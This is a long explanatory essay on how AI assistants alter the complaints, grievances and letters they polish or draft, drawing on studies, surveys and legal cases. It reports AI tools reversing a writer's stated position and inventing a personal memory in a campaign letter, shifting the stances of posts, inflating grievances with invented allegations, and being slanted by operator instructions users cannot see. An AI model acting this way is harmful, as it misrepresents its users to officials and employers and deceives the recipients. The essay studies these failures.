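None of the texts were formal complaints, and hostile messages are not necessarily serious. A message that calls a clerk an idiot over a late parcel may score higher for toxicity than a calm report of an assault. Removing the insult may help the customer, because it gives the clerk's manager one less reason to dismiss the complaint.

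Distress is closer to what a complaint handler needs to notice. Llama made messages sound more distressed on average, but it added more distress to calm messages than to distressed ones, so the difference between them shrank. When asked for a professional tone, it kept 78% of the distress signal, compared with 91% for Qwen3-14B. MEZZO doesn't distinguish a writer's own insults from insults the writer is quoting, which may be part of the allegation.

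MEZZO does not check facts either. The reader could identify the topic almost as well after polishing as before, but the stockroom complaint would still be about a supervisor and a stockroom even if polishing removed the detail about the grabbed arm.

### Same facts, different decision

If wording affects how a reader sees a complaint, it may also affect what the complainant gets. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this on AI models, using real complaints about banks and other financial companies sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and home areas. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible outcome, then chose between no action, a correction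 without payment, and money.

In the main test of 1,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and about 3% for Jev. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, so these disagreements are not trivial. For almost 15% of complaints, at least one of the 36 versions got a different decision about money from the others.

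Some of the inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini's decisions has nothing to do with wording, since nearly 3% of them changed when it decided identical texts again. Some rewrites also broke the instruction to preserve the facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%, and they often disagreed about which rewrites had such a change. However, GPT-4o-mini's decisions were almost as inconsistent among the rewrites that passed the check, so altered facts probably explain little of the inconsistency.

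Versions that made the writer sound older, college-educated or better off did slightly better on average, but the gap in how often they won money was never more than half a percentage point. By Priest's main comparison, changing the facts affected the three systems' decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changing the style. For the factual changes, Priest had a model make two versions of each of 200 complaints. One added a documented bank error and a financial loss, and the other recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two. An assistant that makes a complaint sound more educated but blurs who caused the loss could therefore do its user much more harm than good.

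Priest also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in one plain, neutral and polite style before the decision, which is close to polishing. This nearly removed the advantage of educated and better-off styles when GPT-4o-mini decided, but it reversed two of Jev's smaller gaps and did not clearly make decisions about the same complaint more consistent. The rewrites were also less emotional. Priest warns that rewriting can erase signs of distress, which some regulators expect companies to notice, and recommends keeping the original for the record and for any human review.

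### Do complaints written with AI win more?

Companies were already receiving many AI-assisted complaints in 2023. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 15.3% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024, which is the source of the often repeated figure of 18%. Their method wrongly attributed about 1.5% of the text from before ChatGPT existed to AI. The slower growth after August 2023 could mean that fewer new people were starting to use AI or that its writing had become harder to detect.

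Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used a stricter test on over 1.1 million CFPB complaints, counting only those that a detector rated at least 99% likely to involve AI. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met this test. Companies gave relief in 49.3% of these cases, compared with 39.9% for complaints probably written by people alone. Relief could be money, a correction to a credit report or an end to a debt collector's calls.

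People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so this gap alone cannot show that AI helped. Relief was also becoming more common. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a rate of 32.5% for the year before ChatGPT. Shin and colleagues therefore looked at how many households in each complainant's ZIP code had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home, both of which predicted AI use. If these affect relief only through AI use, researchers can use them to separate the effect of AI from differences between users and non-users. On that assumption, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

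The assumption has some support, because neither fact predicted relief before ChatGPT. It could still be wrong if something else changed in the same areas after 2022, such as the activity of credit-repair companies that file complaints for customers. Shin and colleagues also argue that AI helped by improving presentation, because the benefit remained after they accounted for what each complaint said. But they measured content with a version of MiniLM, the embedding model from the essay study, and it can miss an altered date or an added legal claim. Their data also don't distinguish people who polished their own complaint from people who had AI draft it.

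In three experiments, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit real complaints and asked 1,010 people to imagine deciding whether to compensate the customer. On a scale from 1 to 7, edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher than the originals in the first experiment. The second, with college graduates who had worked in finance, gave almost the same result. The advantage was 0.17 in the third, which used new complaints and kept the edited versions no longer than the originals. Some of the benefit in the first two experiments may therefore have come from the edited complaints being longer.

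Edits for professionalism had the largest estimated effect in the first experiment, at 0.38 points, although the differences between types of edit were small. In MEZZO, the request for professionalism removed the most hostility. The same sort of edit quite possibly hides a writer's anger and improves their chance of a refund. Shin and colleagues designed the edits to keep the facts constant, but when they checked the edited texts in a pilot study, they asked people about clarity, coherence and professionalism, not about whether each fact had been preserved.

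AI can also make a complaint less successful by inflating it. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026) says companies often ignore travellers' letters that are full of fraud accusations, legal threats and citations of laws that sometimes do not exist. One cruise passenger regretted buying a $25,000 ring and asked Claude about it. Claude told her she was a victim of fraud and advised her to dispute the charge, although she had bought the ring willingly and still had it. In these cases, AI gave advice and drafted text rather than polishing what people had written. Couch-Friedman also sees few of the letters that work, because she is a consumer advocate whom people contact after their own complaints have failed.

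Any advantage that AI gave complainants in early 2024 may have changed since. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, four times as many as in 2023. Complaints about credit reports account for nearly all of the growth. The report links the rise to language models and AI agents that let "bad actors" submit duplicate and false complaints, but gives no new estimate of how many complaints involve AI. Companies reported giving money in fewer than 1% of cases in 2025 and other relief in 37%. The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting company before complaining, and plans new identity checks.

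Elsewhere there are only impressions of how common AI-assisted complaints have become. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party said AI played a part in half of the emails her team received, according to Kommersant (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has had a surge of complaints that people compiled with AI. Its commissioners have asked people to send "something short and to the point".

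## Workplace complaints written with AI

A complaint about a manager or colleague usually goes first to a line manager or the HR department. If they can't settle it informally, someone investigates, and an employee who is unhappy with the result may take the dispute to a tribunal or court. HR needs to know who did what, how urgent the problem is and whether the company could face a legal claim. An investigator turns the complaint into a list of allegations to put to the people involved. A tribunal may read it years later to find out what the employee told the employer, and when.

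In Britain, the public body Acas publishes a code of practice for handling grievances (formal complaints by employees). Churm (2026) explains in *Grievances Written By A Bot*, an article for the law firm Kingsley Napley, that the employer must investigate, hold a meeting, let the employee bring a companion, give a written decision and offer an appeal. Tribunals can raise compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably fails to follow the code. Churm adds that the employer must investigate every allegation that is reasonably capable of investigation, however broad the complaint. HR may therefore have to investigate allegations that an AI tool added, and may never learn of those it removed.

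### What employers have noticed

Most of the figures on AI in workplace complaints come from companies that sell advice or insurance to employers. The law firm Irwin Mitchell polled 200 HR professionals in the UK for *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025). Sixty percent suspected that an employee had used AI in at least one grievance, and a third had been involved in a tribunal claim or other litigation that they believed an employee had prepared with AI. Fifty-two percent found AI-drafted grievances harder to resolve, which they blamed on overly formal or legalistic language and a lack of personal context.

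The 60% figure is the share of HR managers who suspected AI use at least once, so it doesn't measure the share of grievances that involved AI. Irwin Mitchell nevertheless opened its announcement by stating that 60% of UK businesses had recently handled grievances generated by AI, a certainty shift that presents suspicion as fact.

Newer surveys suggest the practice is spreading. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders across Europe in August and September 2026. According to LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), a sponsored article about the results, 74% reported that employees were using AI more to prepare complaints, grievances or legal claims. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed 501 UK employers. Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes* reports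 that 33% of those that had seen an increase in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes named AI-written complaints as a contributing factor. The headline wrongly implies that this is a third of all employers.

These are all impressions, and they depend on what makes a reader suspect AI. *AI Tools Are Changing How Workers Complain to Their Employers* (2025), by the US law firm Parker Poe, calls the em dash a good giveaway, although plenty of people use em dashes. In Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), the employment lawyer Owen John lists great length, repetition, many sub-headings, legal terms, American spelling and a sudden change from the employee's usual style. Long, legalistic complaints show most of these signs, but a short complaint that an assistant has softened may show none of them, and HR would probably just think it reasonable. The surveys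 therefore can't measure softening, and they may make inflation look more typical.

The lawyers also disagree about what complaints were like before AI. Parker Poe recalls many of them as a stream of consciousness, while Pinsent Masons' *AI-driven grievances require ‘human centred’ response from UK firms* describes the usual complaint as a short, factual account. AI has therefore made clear documents worse if Pinsent Masons is right, but has only replaced one kind of confusing document with another if Parker Poe is.

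### Complaints that grow

In *'It dramatically increases the time HR has to spend on these things'* (Dobson, 2026), two Toronto lawyers give consistent accounts of AI inflating workplace complaints. Randy Ai imagines an employee who would like a fourth week of vacation. Instead of asking a manager, the employee uses a chatbot and sends HR a long email accusing the company of breaking employment law. Lai-King Hum says a harassment complaint used to state who harassed the employee and when, but now it also gives the legal definition of harassment. She sees nothing wrong with this in itself, but says these complaints take HR much longer to deal with.

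Dan Wilband, a lawyer in New Brunswick, says some complaints run to dozens or even hundreds of pages and allege harassment, discrimination, reprisal and constructive dismissal together. Constructive dismissal usually means an employee had to resign because the employer seriously broke the contract, so the label makes little sense for someone who still has the job and wants to keep it. Churm describes a similar pattern in Britain, where a grievance about one incident of unfair treatment may also cite discrimination, whistleblowing and breach of contract.

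A wrong label can also hide that an essential part of a claim is missing. Parker Poe describes long complaints that allege a hostile work environment and quote the legal remedies. In most US states, that claim requires a link to a protected characteristic such as race or gender. On a closer reading, the complaints are about work decisions or conflicts between colleagues and mention no such link.

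Most of these accounts concern drafting. Randy Ai describes someone telling a chatbot about an incident by voice and getting back a five-page discrimination complaint with instructions on where to file it. A tool used this way has to select what to include, using only one side's account. Elaine Huttley, Irwin Mitchell's head of employment, says AI sometimes gets the law wrong but more often exaggerates how badly the employer has breached the employee's rights and how much money a claim might bring. The accounts don't establish how often these problems occur when people write the full complaint themselves and ask AI only to improve the grammar.

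### When the employee can't explain the complaint

In an April 2026 article for SHRM, the US association for HR professionals, Rachel Reddick, a lawyer who investigates workplace complaints in California, described receiving a complaint of several pages that was tightly organised, very confident and full of legal terms. When she interviewed the complainant, they gave an unfocused account, were unclear about key details and withdrew some of the allegations. Reddick says such experiences are no longer isolated. Some people can't explain terms like "pretext" or "retaliatory animus" in their own complaints, some say they never meant to allege discrimination, and some deny that an event in the complaint took place. She suspects that the AI may have invented such events.

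Not all of these are signs of a false complaint. Reddick separates a complaint into its framing (the labels), its allegations (what the person says happened) and its evidence. Suppose an employee's complaint alleges "retaliatory animus" because her manager cut her hours a week after she reported him. The phrase is framing, the cut in hours is the allegation, and the old and new rotas are evidence. If she doesn't know what "animus" means, her allegation about the hours still stands, but if she says her hours never changed, the complaint contains a false allegation.

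Reddick argues that AI can improve the framing without improving the other two parts. An investigator who finds one invented incident may start to doubt the real ones. The employer may also later use the difference between the employee's complaint and her interview against her. She would struggle to show that a chatbot caused the difference unless she had kept what she originally typed.

Reddick's article describes one investigator's experience, and nobody has counted how often complainants back down in this way. People also withdrew allegations before chatbots existed, because they were frightened or had exaggerated in anger. But Churm reports the same problem in Britain, where employees have been unable to elaborate on allegations in their own grievances.

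### How milder wording can cost legal protection

US law bars employers from punishing people for opposing discrimination. According to guidance from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, opposition can be informal and does not have to include words like "harassment" or "discrimination". But the circumstances must show that the person is resisting what they see as a possible violation, and they must reasonably and honestly believe that the conduct is illegal or could become so if repeated.

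A National Law Review article on the EEOC's guidance explains that even an ambiguous complaint counts if someone could reasonably interpret it as opposing unlawful discrimination. According to Frantz Ward's *The EEOC’s Enforcement Guidance Sanctions an Expanded View of Workplace Retaliation*, a broad complaint of "unfair" treatment may be enough if the circumstances suggest that the unfairness involved discrimination. But this is the agency's interpretation of the law, and a court may take a narrower view.

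The test protects people who write plainly, because they can describe what happened without knowing any law. But it means an edit can remove the only words that connect the complaint to discrimination. The table gives two invented examples, each with a softened and an inflated version.

| What the employee wrote | Softened | Inflated |
|---|---|---|
| "My supervisor calls me Grandma and says the late shift needs younger people." | "I have had communication difficulties with my supervisor about shifts." | "I am the victim of a systematic campaign of unlawful age discrimination." |
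| "On 12 May my manager told me to sign off the forklift check, although nobody had done it." | "There have been communication difficulties around safety procedures." | "The company is committing criminal breaches of health and safety law." |

The first employee's own sentence contains no legal term, but anyone in HR can see that it is about age. The softened version could describe a mix-up over the rota. If she works in the United States and her supervisor cuts her hours after she sends it, she will need other messages, conversations or circumstances to show that her employer knew she was complaining about discrimination.

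The inflated version does express opposition to discrimination, so it may protect her better than the softened one. But it leaves out both remarks and adds a "systematic campaign" that she never described. If she tells an investigator that she doesn't know of any campaign, she damages her credibility. If she says she never thought the problem was her age, the employer can argue that she had no honest belief in discrimination.

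The second employee's complaint could count as whistleblowing in Britain. British law forbids employers to punish a worker for a "protected disclosure", meaning a disclosure of information about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. The central question in the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB [2018] EWCA Civ 1436* (2018) was how much information a worker has to give.

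Karen Kilraine managed education projects for a London council. In December 2009 she wrote to the council about "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". She later claimed that the council had treated her badly because of this letter and other complaints. In July 2014 an employment tribunal threw out the part of her claim that relied on the letter. On appeal, a judge agreed that the letter was not a protected disclosure. He found the passage "far too vague" and said "inappropriate" could "cover a multitude of sins". The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in June 2018.

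The court held that a disclosure needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. It used a hospital example from an earlier case, in which "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, but "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is too general on its own.

Both rewrites of the forklift complaint would probably fail this test. The softened version describes no wrongdoing. The inflated one closely resembles the hospital sentence that was too general, and its legal language doesn't make up for the missing facts. Only the employee's own sentence includes a date, an act and a person, and the danger it describes is easy to understand.

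The court also took context into account. If a worker takes a manager to a ward, points at needles left lying around and says only that the hospital is breaking safety rules, the worker has made a protected disclosure. The writer of a vague letter may therefore be able to rely on what both sides already knew. Kilraine and her lawyers didn't identify any context that would supply the missing details.

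Facts alone are not always enough either. In a June 2010 email, Kilraine quoted what her manager had said when she raised a concern about a child's safety. The court accepted that the email had enough factual content, but it still failed, partly because the facts didn't tend to show that the council had broken a legal duty.

Kilraine wrote her letter long before chatbots could have edited it, so people can be this vague without AI. The court also applied the law as it stood before June 2013. Since then, a worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and many complaints about personal treatment will fail that test however precise they are. Whistleblowing law isn't the only protection available, since a worker who complains of discrimination may have a separate claim. Still, the case shows that a court can reject a complaint because the worker wrote a phrase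 like "inappropriate behaviour" instead of describing what somebody did. AI assistants can produce such phrases when someone asks for a professional tone.

### When managers and HR use AI

Employers use these tools too. LawFuel reports that 94% of the respondents to Littler's survey were using AI in HR or employment law work, although that could range from sorting CVs to writing dismissal letters.

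Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied how models write and rewrite HR emails. They named the paper after a 1988 book by Robert Jackall about how corporate managers learn to avoid putting bad news on record. The researchers built a game in which people play an HR officer at a fictional company. In the five scenarios, the player has to:

- refuse a new employee a private office
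- settle a feud between two colleagues
- persuade a remote worker with a new baby to return to the office
- find out why a senior engineer is unhappy
- get a dismissed engineer to reflect on his mistakes before a possible return.

The study covered more than 600 emails written by people, by models, or by people and then rewritten by a model. GPT-4o replied in character as the employee and then judged whether each email had achieved its goal. Gemini 3 Flash scored each email from 1 to 7 for empathy and formality.

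The models' emails were mostly warm and formal, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they moved them towards this style, and the emails furthest from it changed the most. One player told the feuding colleagues that they would both be fired if they didn't work together. Nguyen and colleagues quote this next to a rewrite that mentions the project's deadline and expresses appreciation. Another player listed "poor work ethic" among the dismissed engineer's core problems, and GPT-4o's version began by acknowledging his effort and time. The paper quotes only short excerpts, so the threat and the criticism may still appear later in the rewrites.

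Rewriting usually improved people's emails by the standards of the game, and in some cases the rewritten emails did better than those that people or models wrote alone. On their own, people achieved the goal in 23.5% of attempts, compared with 54% for Kimi K2, the best model. One scenario involved refusing someone a private office, where a warmer email is probably better. In that scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each succeeded about 40% of the time when they wrote the email themselves and nearly 100% of the time when they rewrote a person's.

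A warning about someone's conduct is different, because the employee has to understand that it is a warning. If a manager asks for a kinder version and the model turns "you will lose your job if this happens again" into a hope for improvement, the employee may not realise how serious things are, and the file may contain no record of a warning. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. They scored tone and success in the game, not whether each fact or condition was kept. The players weren't real managers, and some were plainly joking or fed up with the game. Two people checked the tone scores, but only for four emails.

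The study also found that one model had trouble writing bluntly. Nguyen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to rewrite AI-written emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. The model failed until they gave it examples of curt emails written by people. They point out that a customer fighting a bureaucracy may need very strong wording to get through. The same could be true of an employee whose first two complaints went unanswered.

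There is only indirect evidence about what happens when an employee asks a model to make a harassment complaint professional. The MEZZO tests, the study of personal stories and the HR game all found changes in tone or style, but none used harassment complaints or counted how often a named act, a date or a threat disappeared. These findings are good reason to expect a milder tone and some reason to worry about changes like those in the stockroom complaint, but they can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

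Laura Kennedy, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, advises HR staff against pasting a grievance back into AI to make sense of it, because the two sides could end up exchanging AI-written replies without reaching the real issue. A summary may also omit important facts. For example, if the employee's AI tool has buried one assault among ten legal labels in a 20-page grievance, HR's summary may leave out the assault but keep the labels. The investigator would then be working from a text that two models had altered.

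Churm also warns employers against using AI to draft the decision on a grievance. The person who signs the letter may have to justify it as a witness in a tribunal, which will be difficult if the reasons came from a model. An employee who recognises AI writing may doubt that anyone considered the complaint properly.

### The case for AI help

Some employees would not complain without help. They may write poorly, work in a second language or not know which details matter. Actuarial Post notes that in the past, employees would often have needed a lawyer to turn information into a formal complaint and research workplace policies. Huttley, who is critical of AI-written grievances, accepts that the tools can help people express their concerns more clearly. In The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026), an employment law expert says AI has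 made Ireland's process for workplace disputes "more accessible".

A chatbot also lets people ask whether they have a valid complaint before anyone at work knows they are considering one. That matters most to someone who fears reprisal, because asking HR or a colleague could alert the person they want to complain about. But employees may upload contracts or personal information about colleagues, and Churm warns that this could breach their own duty of confidentiality. Kennedy thinks employers could reduce the need for AI by making it safe to raise problems informally, which suggests that some employees turn to AI because they don't feel able to talk to their managers.

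Randy Ai says the barrier to complaining is the lowest he has seen in 16 years of practice. He is describing a burden on employers, but the same change helps people with good complaints as well as bad ones. To judge whether it does more good than harm, we would need to know how many of the additional complaints are justified, and none of the surveys measured that. The respondents were employers, who notice the extra pages but can't easily tell which employees would otherwise have kept quiet. The study of US consumer complaints found that AI probably raised people's chance of getting relief. A workplace dispute is harder to settle with a refund, though, and the complainant often has to keep working with the person they accused.

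AI help is easiest to defend when it leaves the content alone. A model can put events in order, correct the grammar and flag a missing date without adding legal claims. Under the EEOC's test, an employee doesn't need to use legal terms, and under the test in *Kilraine*, facts matter more than accusations. So a tool that helps someone write "on 12 May my manager told me to sign" gives them most of what a lawyer would want from a first complaint.

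### Asking for the employee's own words

The lawyers largely agree that employers should take the complaint seriously, whoever or whatever wrote it, and talk to the employee early. Churm recommends asking at a first meeting what happened, what worries the employee most and what outcome they want. HR should then give the employee a written list of the issues it will investigate. Churm also suggests that grievance policies should encourage people to use their own words, and should promise to look for the core concern however they frame it. Kennedy thinks employers should use their own words too.

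Reddick would also ask whether the employee used any writing aids, templates or technology. She recommends putting the question neutrally and mentioning that many people get help organising their thoughts. An employee who feels accused of cheating may hide the AI use, and then the investigator can't find out which parts of the complaint came from the tool. The investigator could also ask for the notes or messages the employee gave the tool, if the employee still has them, because these show what the employee claimed before any rewriting.

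Interviews also have weaknesses. Some people turn to AI because they find it hard to explain themselves, and they may find it even harder in front of HR. Someone describing an assault may leave out things they managed to type at home. Reddick warns against disadvantaging people who can't describe their experience in sophisticated terms. The employer also benefits if the "core" complaint turns out to be small. Sharing the list of issues with the employee helps with this, because they can object if something is missing.

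An employee who sent a vague letter can also regain some legal protection by speaking up at a meeting. The EEOC's guidance covers informal opposition, and the Court of Appeal's hospital example involves a spoken disclosure. So an employee who wrote about "communication difficulties" can still tell HR about the forklift check, and may be protected from then on. But if the manager punished her between the letter and the meeting, her claim may depend on what the letter said.

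## A letter to an attorney general rewritten to say the opposite

An employee can correct a misleading complaint at a meeting with HR, but someone who writes to a public official about a lawsuit or a new rule rarely gets that chance. In August 2026 Rachel Antell, who researches archive footage for documentaries, tried to thank California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for a lawsuit through a campaign website, which rewrote her message to ask him to drop the lawsuit.

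Bonta had led 12 state attorneys general in suing to stop Paramount Skydance from buying Warner Bros. Discovery for $110 billion, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026). A month later, a new group called Neighbors for Strong Communities began texting Californians to ask for messages against the suit. The texts warned of thousands of lost jobs, because Paramount's chief executive had reportedly threatened to move the studio to Texas, as The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) describes. ("Astroturf" is a name for campaigns that pretend to come from ordinary people.)

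*I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* (2026) is Antell's account, with screenshots. She opened the group's site on 20 August. It offered to help her write to Bonta and suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. She instead typed 14 words thanking Bonta "for working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs". The site then displayed a notice that it was preparing a personalized message from what she had shared.

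Moments later a draft appeared in Antell's email account, ready to send and signed with her name, email address and ZIP code. It recalled a time when "finding consistent work felt impossible" and ended by urging Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger, though Antell had written nothing like either statement.

The tool drafted the letter rather than polishing it, but Antell had stated a position. The tool reversed that position and invented a memory to support the new one.

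### The operator's reply

Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group, also founded Influent, which supplies the group's AI tool. He emailed Antell after her article appeared, and she quotes the email in a follow-up for The Contrarian. He conceded that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards against "inventing or inferring personal details about a participant". Those safeguards would address the false memory, but he doesn't mention the reversed position in the passages she quotes.

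Kelly also pointed out that Antell had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and submitted a contrary answer to see how the system would react. Antell agrees that she understood the campaign's purpose, and she openly opposes the merger. This matters for estimating how common the problem was, since most people who followed the link may have wanted to help the campaign. Her intent doesn't explain why the tool wrote a letter contradicting her stated view instead of stopping to tell her that the campaign only sent letters opposing the lawsuit.

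By the time of the follow-up, the site's survey had closed, and Antell found no notice advising earlier participants to check their letters. Outsiders don't know which model the tool used, what instructions it had, how many people received a letter that contradicted them or how many of those letters reached Bonta. Kelly says the campaign operates independently of Paramount but won't name its funders. Paramount and the states have since reached a settlement, according to NPR's *California Attorney General Bonta says states made demands in Paramount-Warner deal* (2026), but there is no evidence that the letters influenced it.

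### What the attorney general receives

If Antell had sent the draft, Bonta's office would have received a personal letter from someone who had apparently struggled to find work and feared for other people's jobs. The office could not have told from the letter that she supported the lawsuit.

Campaigns have supplied letters for people to sign since long before AI, and it isn't dishonest for a group to ask its supporters to send the same text. Kelly's defense is partly that his group is an advocacy organization with clear positions. But a person can read an ordinary form letter before deciding to sign it, and an official who receives 5,000 identical copies can see that they come from one campaign and that up to 5,000 people were willing to sign the text. When a model writes each letter differently and adds a personal story, the common origin is harder to see, and the stories look like independent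 evidence about people's lives.

Some older campaigns were worse. Antell recalls that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on the US repeal of net neutrality rules in 2017 were fake. Techdirt's fiercely critical *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* adds that the telecom industry used the names of fake and dead people. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate a suspected AI campaign against clean air rules, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, which supports the rules, said someone may have submitted comments in people's names without their consent.

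A case like Antell's is harder to detect than a comment submitted in a dead person's name. If Antell had pressed Send too quickly and an investigator later phoned to ask whether she had used the site and sent a letter, she would have answered yes to both. The investigator would have had to ask what she thought about the merger to discover that the letter misstated her view.

A tool can also misrepresent public opinion without changing any letter. Antell reports a Knoxville resident's account of the group's earlier campaign about surveillance cameras. The resident said the site produced a message to the county commission for people whose answers supported the cameras, but didn't offer one to opponents or the undecided. If that is right, the letters together would have misled the commission about local opinion even if each one was accurate.

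### The model or its instructions

The *operator* is the company or group that deploys an assistant and writes its standing instructions, which the user normally can't see. The operator's instructions, the model's own tendencies or both can distort a letter. The essay experiments involved no campaign group, but GPT-5 mini still turned an argument against self-driving cars into qualified support for them. In Antell's case, the draft supported the operator's goal.

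Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied both causes in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They first examined the tendencies of nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight have downloadable weights, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The models improved old Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and turned one-sentence arguments into posts on abortion and seven other topics, including gun control and the death penalty.

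Every model had standing instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The requests were to improve a post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version, so none was limited to grammar. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing its embedding with those of human-written texts from each side.

In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded every rewrite that switched sides, reasoning that a user would be unlikely to post it. Even among the remaining posts, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted the stance towards "in favor" on five of the six Twitter topics and against atheism on the sixth. The other models mostly followed a similar pattern. In one example, the score of a mild feminist post rose from 0.70 to 0.97 after Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it.

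The rewrites that reversed a text's position are closer to what happened to Antell. The table gives the share of texts that the classifiers labeled as taking the opposite position after rewriting.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
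| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 12% | 0.7% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Gun control (drafted from an argument) | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty (drafted from an argument) | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Luna reversed the writer's position much less often than Gemma on most topics, but it still turned one in five arguments against gun control into arguments for it.

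Some of these reversals are real. One post sarcastically called it "SO ALARMING" that ice was cracking in the summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote it as a worried post about Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder as one with #ProChoice.

Others may be mistakes by the classifiers, which were right about 87% of the time on the original Twitter posts. No people rated the rewrites. Random mistakes wouldn't produce a split of 61% to 0.4%, but a systematic error might. Models tend to make text more upbeat, and a classifier could mistake an upbeat tone for support. That would help explain why Gemma moved posts in favor of both Clinton and Trump. Perhaps it would also help explain why Gemma moved posts against atheism, since many posts on that side were religious messages that a model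 could easily make more uplifting.

The opinions in a model's own statements seem to predict its edits somewhat. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model for a statement on each topic and found a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between the opinion in the statement and the direction of the edits. Belem and colleagues had found no such link for scientific claims, so the effect may be limited to questions of opinion. Even on those questions there was an exception, because the models' statements about atheism were favorable but their edits went against it.

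To see how far instructions could change these tendencies, Tsirtsis and colleagues added one sentence to Gemma's standing instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. The more liberal the sentence, the more the edits favored Clinton and the less they favored Trump. Conservative sentences weakened the shift in favor of abortion and even reversed it. The user's request and the instruction to keep the meaning stayed the same. An operator can therefore make edits lean either way politically by adding a sentence that the user never sees.

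A model can reverse a writer's position without being told to, but Antell's 14 words contained no sarcasm to misread. The draft ended with the campaign's own demand and included an invented memory that fit the question on the form. Instructions or a template that assumed every participant agreed with the campaign would explain both. Testing this would require running her words through the same model with and without the group's instructions, which the group hasn't published.

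### One line in the instructions for Grok

X (formerly Twitter) has published the instructions for its "Explain this post" button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run this kind of test there. The button asks X's chatbot, Grok, for background on someone else's post. A slanted explanation may change what readers think of the post, but they can still compare it with the original. The recipient of an edited letter can't do that, because the edit has replaced the author's words.

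The test used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016. Grok explained each post five times in three bullet points, which gave 1,170 claims, and GPT-5.4 classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's view and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

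They then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. Only one of them clearly increased the imbalance: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for unashamed of an unpopular opinion.) This line accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the difference that remained without it was not statistically significant.

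The line is an instruction to be objective, and it doesn't mention abortion. X may not have intended or even noticed its effect on this topic. So even when an operator's instruction caused a distortion, the operator may not have wanted it, and reading the instructions isn't enough to predict their effects. The test covered one topic and a small set of old posts, and it used Grok through a developer connection instead of the live button.

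### How small shifts could add up

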